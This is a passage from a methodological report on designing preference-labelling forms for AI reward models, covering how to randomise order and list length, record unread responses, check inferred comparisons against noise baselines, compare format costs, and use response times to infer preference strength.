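Dividing the second by the first removes q and gives (3 + c)/(1 + c) = 1.8. The solution is c = 1.5 and q = 50%, so the developer recovers C's true weight relative to B and how often labellers read C.

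The estimate is sensitive to the assumption of a constant reading rate. Suppose labellers read C in 50% of sets of three but 60% of pairs, as they might if pairs are less tiring. C then wins 36% of its comparisons with B, and the same equations give a weight of 0.72 and a reading rate of 86%. The weight wrongly puts C below B, but both numbers look plausible, so the developer might not notice the error. If labellers read C in every pair, the equations would give a negative weight, and the developer would at least know that the model had failed.

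Cattaneo and colleagues model attention more realistically. As Wang explains, they let the chance of considering one option depend on whether a person considers another. Their main condition is that removing an option outside a given set can't make people less likely to consider exactly that set. This allows labellers to read more carefully when there is less to read. The drawback is that several preference orders may fit the same choices, so the method reports every order that the data can't rule out.

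The developer can also vary something that affects reading but not quality, as Lee and Son did with the pages of New York's school directory. Suppose the form shows C in full to some labellers, chosen at random, and hides most of it behind a "show more" button for the rest. C wins 33.3% of choices in the first group and 16.7% in the second, so the button halves how often labellers read it. C's weight still depends on how many labellers in the first group read it. If all of them did, its weight is 1.5 times B's and it ranks below A, but if only 80% did, its weight is 2.14 times B's and it ranks above A. The developer therefore needs at least one condition in which they know how often labellers read the response.

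Rational inattention models need still more variation. They require the two separate influences that Wang uses, one on payoffs and one on how hard payoffs are to learn about. People must know in advance how much the first influence changes the payoff. In Wang's study of online workers, the posted reward is the first influence, and the task description helps provide the second. More workers accept as the reward rises, which shows the lowest reward each would take. Comparing these thresholds across clearer and vaguer descriptions then separates workers' preferences from the difficulty of learning about the task. The estimated difficulty was close to zero when a description stated both the type and amount of work.

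Labelling has no obvious substitute for the reward. The aim is to learn what labellers think of a response's quality, and a bonus for choosing that response would change what they report. Planted errors could change quality by a known amount, but labellers wouldn't know about an error in advance if they had to find it themselves. To meet Wang's condition, the form would have to describe the error before labellers start reading, for example with a note that one response gives a wrong date.

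## Collecting rankings that allow the assumption to be checked

Most of the checks so far need information that ordinary labelling data don't include, such as how often labellers read each response. A developer who is still designing the labelling form can arrange to collect it.

### What to randomise

Software can show the responses in a different random order to each labeller. *Analyzing Ballot Order Effects When Voters Rank Candidates* notes that full randomisation is often considered the best remedy for order effects in elections, but is hard to carry out. The paper also warns that some people rank by following a pattern on the page instead of their preferences.

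Shuffling the responses doesn't remove rankings based on page position, but it stops them from favouring any one response. Suppose attentive labellers prefer b to a 73% of the time, but 30% of labellers rank responses from the top of the page down. If a always appears above b, b wins only 51% of comparisons. If the order is random, b wins 66%, so b clearly leads, although the estimated reward gap is 0.67 instead of 1. Recording each response's position also helps to detect ranking by position. With four responses in random order, only one full ranking in 24 (4.2%) should match the page order by chance, so a much higher share suggests that some labellers are ranking by position.

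The form can also set list length at random, for example by requiring half the labellers to rank exactly two of four responses and the other half to rank all four. List length is then unrelated to preferences, as weak truth-telling requires. Comparing the two groups also tests whether unranked responses are really worse. If labellers in both groups read all four responses, each response should reach the top two equally often in both groups. If one response does so in 30% of the full rankings but only 20% of the short lists, labellers may be overlooking it when they don't have to rank all four.

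When labellers may stop early, randomly varying the maximum number of responses they can rank shows how often that limit cuts a ranking short. Suppose 80% of labellers with two places fill both, and 60% of those with four places rank at least three responses. If the limit doesn't otherwise change how people rank, about three quarters (60/80) of the labellers who filled both places would have ranked more responses had the form allowed it.

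The software should also randomise the size of the shown set, so that difficult prompts don't all end up in the larger sets.

A developer can measure reading rates by planting a response that any reader would rank first, such as the only correct answer to an easy question, and varying its position. If labellers rank it first 96% of the time at the top of the page and 78% at the bottom, about a fifth of the labellers who would have noticed it at the top missed it at the bottom. This gives the consideration-set models the known reading rate they lacked, at least for responses of similar length.

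### Recording why a response has no rank

Some forms separate a few of the reasons for a missing preference. In *PairPref* (2026), annotators selected every acceptable reply and could also mark a case as uncertain, which the researchers distinguished from a judgment that no reply was acceptable. *Aya Model* (2024) describes a form with separate options for when both completions are good, both are bad, or the prompt is incomprehensible.

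None of these options shows that a labeller skipped a response. To show that, the form needs separate marks for "worse", "tied" and "not read". Labellers will hide what they skipped if admitting it reduces their pay, but they have a reason to skip more if it doesn't. One compromise is to allow a limited number of "not read" marks without penalty.

These marks change the estimate. With the earlier weights of 4 for b, 3 for a, 2 for c and 1 for d, if a labeller returns "b, then a", marks c as worse and marks d as not read, the developer leaves d out of the calculation. The list then has a probability of 4/9 × 3/5 = 0.27 instead of 0.20, and d's reward doesn't fall. Leaving d out is right if the labeller's reason for skipping it had nothing to do with its quality.

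How often a labeller marks ties depends partly on habit. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, the share of pairs marked as ties ranged from 0% to 25.7% across annotators. Developers should therefore store a labeller identifier with each ranking, so that a tie from someone who rarely marks them can count for more.

Asking labellers to score each response before ranking them is another way to find skipped responses. Annotators for the language model *Command A* (2025) scored each response from 1 to 5 before choosing between them. If the form allows blank scores, a blank suggests that the labeller didn't judge that response.

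The record for each list should include every response shown, its position, the number of places allowed, the number filled and any marks. Reading and choosing should be timed separately. *The Extended Crosswise Model Adjusted for Random Answering* (2024), on a survey technique for sensitive questions, recommends separate times for the instructions and the answers because a single total makes random answers harder to detect. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), raters comparing audio clips had to submit their overall choice, which the software then locked, before they saw more detailed questions. The same design would keep time spent on later questions out of the time recorded for the choice.

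Developers should also be careful about which labelling times they discard. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* left out times far from the median to reduce the effect of breaks. That is sensible when estimating how long labelling takes, but very short times can indicate that a labeller did not read the responses.

### Asking again about unranked responses

The most direct check is to have a labeller later compare the lowest response they ranked with one they left unranked. If weak truth-telling holds, they should prefer the ranked response. The developer picks the unranked response at random and shows the labeller only these two, with the earlier list hidden.

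Suppose the developer re-asks labellers about 200 such pairs and they prefer the unranked response in 60. The violation rate is 30%, with a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7/200) = 3.2 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 24% to 36%.

Noise alone would cause some of these reversals, especially because weaker responses tend to make the list when the labeller happens to perceive them favourably. In the example with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, labellers who read all four responses and return top-2 lists would reverse 42% of these comparisons if their noise were independent each time. A violation rate of 30% is therefore not, on its own, evidence against weak truth-telling.

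The developer can find out how many reversals noise alone would produce by asking the same labellers to repeat pairs they already ranked. In the three-day retest from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants preferred the same response in 51 of 75 pairs overall. In the other 24 (32%), they chose the other response or no longer had a preference. If a project's baseline were that high, a 30% violation rate would give no reason to doubt the unranked responses.

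Suppose instead that the labellers repeat 200 ranked pairs and reverse only 30 of them, or 15%. The violation rate is then 15 points above the baseline, with a 95% interval of about 7 to 23 points. If they reversed 50, the excess would be 5 points, with an interval from −4 to 14. Reliably detecting a 5-point excess would take about 1,250 pairs of each kind.

Researchers can also use the baseline to estimate how many inferred comparisons are false. King (2024), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, studies surveys in which people choose between profiles that differ in several features. Using at least 13 surveys with 9,472 respondents, he finds that adding one question is enough to estimate how reliably people answer and to correct the results.

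A similar correction is possible here if every answer has the same chance of being wrong. A baseline of 15% implies an error rate of about 8%, because two answers disagree when exactly one of them is wrong (2 × 0.08 × 0.92 ≈ 0.15). The share of inferred comparisons that are false is then

(0.30 − 0.08) / (1 − 2 × 0.08) = 26%

Only 8% of the stated comparisons are false, compared with 26% of the inferred ones. This difference could arise if, for example, labellers never read 43% of the unranked responses and half of those were better than the lowest-ranked response. As a rough remedy, the developer could train on each inferred comparison with a label of 0.74 instead of 1, like the fractional labels for weak preferences described earlier.

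The repeated pairs used as a baseline must be about as close in quality as the pairs used to test the assumption. In the example with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, labellers would reverse the order of their own top two 48% of the time, but would prefer an unranked response to their second choice only 42% of the time, because the top two tend to be closer in quality. Using the top two as the baseline could therefore hide a real problem. A better baseline comes from the labellers who had to rank all four responses. The developer can ask them again to compare their second choice with one of the two responses below it, chosen at random. These pairs match the test pairs, except that the labeller stated the order. If labellers order the last places carelessly, even this baseline will be too high.

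The same person should answer both times, since a second labeller may have different tastes. The form should also reverse the order of the responses the second time, so that a habit of choosing the first one doesn't look like consistency. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used this approach when annotators rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale. After a long delay, every repeated rating was within one point of the original. The researchers also included pairs of identical responses to check attention, and 46 of 48 ratings gave these the maximum similarity. People may be less consistent about which response they prefer than about how similar two responses are.

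### What each format costs

Reading takes most of a labeller's time when responses are long. MeasuringU's *How Hard Is It to Rank Items in Surveys?* estimates that ranking short survey items takes about 7 seconds plus 5 seconds per item, or 27 seconds for four items. Reading four long responses could take several minutes.

The table compares formats on the assumptions that reading a response takes 60 seconds, filling each place in the ranking takes 10 seconds, all the responses are equally good, and labellers read every response and rank with equal care throughout. The second column gives the information in one answer, measured in independent pairwise comparisons.

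| Format | Worth in separate pairs | Time | Worth per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair | 1 | 130 seconds | 0.46 |
| Best of four | 1.5 | 250 seconds | 0.36 |
| Top 2 of four | 2.8 | 260 seconds | 0.65 |
| Full ranking of four | 3.8 | 270 seconds | 0.85 |

A best-of-four choice is the least efficient, because the labeller reads four responses but reports only which is best. Ordering the last two responses takes only 10 more seconds and is as useful as comparing a new pair. A developer who pays for all four to be read should therefore usually ask for the full ranking, which also means that none of the order has to be inferred.

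*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes the usual argument for rankings, that ordering five responses is faster than judging all ten pairs separately. It gives no timings, and the ranking carries less information, equal to about 5.4 independent pairs rather than 10. The simulations in *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025) count a ranking of several texts as one call, the same as a single pair. That may suit an AI judge that charges per call, but it ignores the extra reading a person would have to do.

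Fewer studies measure how long each format takes. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues had people judge the same eight texts in different formats. Scoring the texts individually took 26 minutes on average, choosing the best and worst from sets of four took 38, and comparing all 28 pairs took 61. Three of the five people they interviewed about the pairwise format found it tedious or exhausting, and some participants began to skim the repetitive texts.

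The formats also led to different conclusions. GPT-4 came first in every format, but the model ranking from pairwise comparisons was uncorrelated with the ranking from best-and-worst choices. With only four models, the lack of correlation could easily be due to chance.

Annotators seem to agree more when they compare pairs than when they give scores. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, the rank correlation between each annotator and the group's consensus ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 for pairs and from 0.71 to 0.87 for scores. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) also found higher agreement for comparisons, but no significant time saving among its eight participants.

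*Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) argues for combining scores with comparisons, because a few scores are enough to establish roughly how good an item is, while comparisons are better at separating close rivals. Labellers could therefore score every response and then rank those with similar scores.

Best-and-worst choices save time on large collections of items. According to *What Makes Sentences Semantically Related* (2021), reliable scores for N items require about 2N sets of four items. Each item then appears in eight sets on average, far more often than a response appears in most preference datasets.

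Extra questions can take little time once the labeller has read the responses. In the study of text spans, labellers took 455 seconds to choose between two long answers and mark good and bad passages, 9% longer than they took just to choose. Marking responses as "tied" or "not read" should add even less time.

When paying labellers to read every response is too expensive, the developer can select one pair for them to compare. In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) generated eight responses per prompt and labelled only the pair whose predicted rewards were closest. The resulting language model was better than those trained on random pairs or on the pairs with the largest difference in predicted reward. However, the labels came from a reward model, and people may find such close pairs hard to judge consistently.

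### Learning strength of preference from response times

Recorded times might also show how strongly labellers prefer one response to another, as they carried some information about the size of the gap in the experiment with tilted bars. *ResponseRank* assumes that people choose faster when their preference is stronger. Since some people work faster than others and long texts take longer to read, it compares times only within groups of similar comparisons, grouped by labeller and by eight ranges of text length.

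The method then ranks comparisons instead of responses. Suppose a labeller compares two pairs of responses of similar length, picking b over a in 40 seconds and c over d in 90 seconds. The faster choice ranks first, the slower one second, and an item with its strength fixed at zero last. The method fits a Plackett–Luce model to this order, using the reward gap in each comparison as its strength. If the gaps are 2 and 1, the probability of this order is 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49. Training raises this probability by making both gaps positive and the first one larger. With one comparison in a group, the method reduces to ordinary Bradley–Terry training.

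In simulations where response times did reflect strength, the method matched Bradley–Terry using 61% to 83% of the data. The researchers then trained reward models on MultiPref, trying several signals of strength, and tested them on the RewardBench 2 benchmark.

| Signal of strength | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| None (Bradley–Terry) | 52.6 |
| Response time | 47.2 |
| Random order | 47.7 |
| Labeller's own statement ("clear" or "slight") | 53.2 |
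| Agreement among four annotations | 55.6 |

Response time did no better than a random order, and both did worse than using no signal. Agreement helped most, matching the final Bradley–Terry score with about 30% fewer pairs. But measuring agreement took four annotations per pair, so the method needed more labels in total. The small gain from stated strength was not statistically significant.

Response time may mostly reflect text length and labellers' habits. Grouping removes only part of this effect, because texts in the same range still differ in length and difficulty, and labellers slow down or take breaks. MultiPref's times also include the extra questions and written justifications that followed each choice, which the researchers think may have hidden any link between response time and strength of preference. Locking each choice before those questions appear would allow a fairer test.

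Careless labelling is a further problem, because *ResponseRank* will treat a two-second choice between unread responses as one of the labeller's strongest preferences. A developer who uses response times to infer preference strength must therefore remove such comparisons first.
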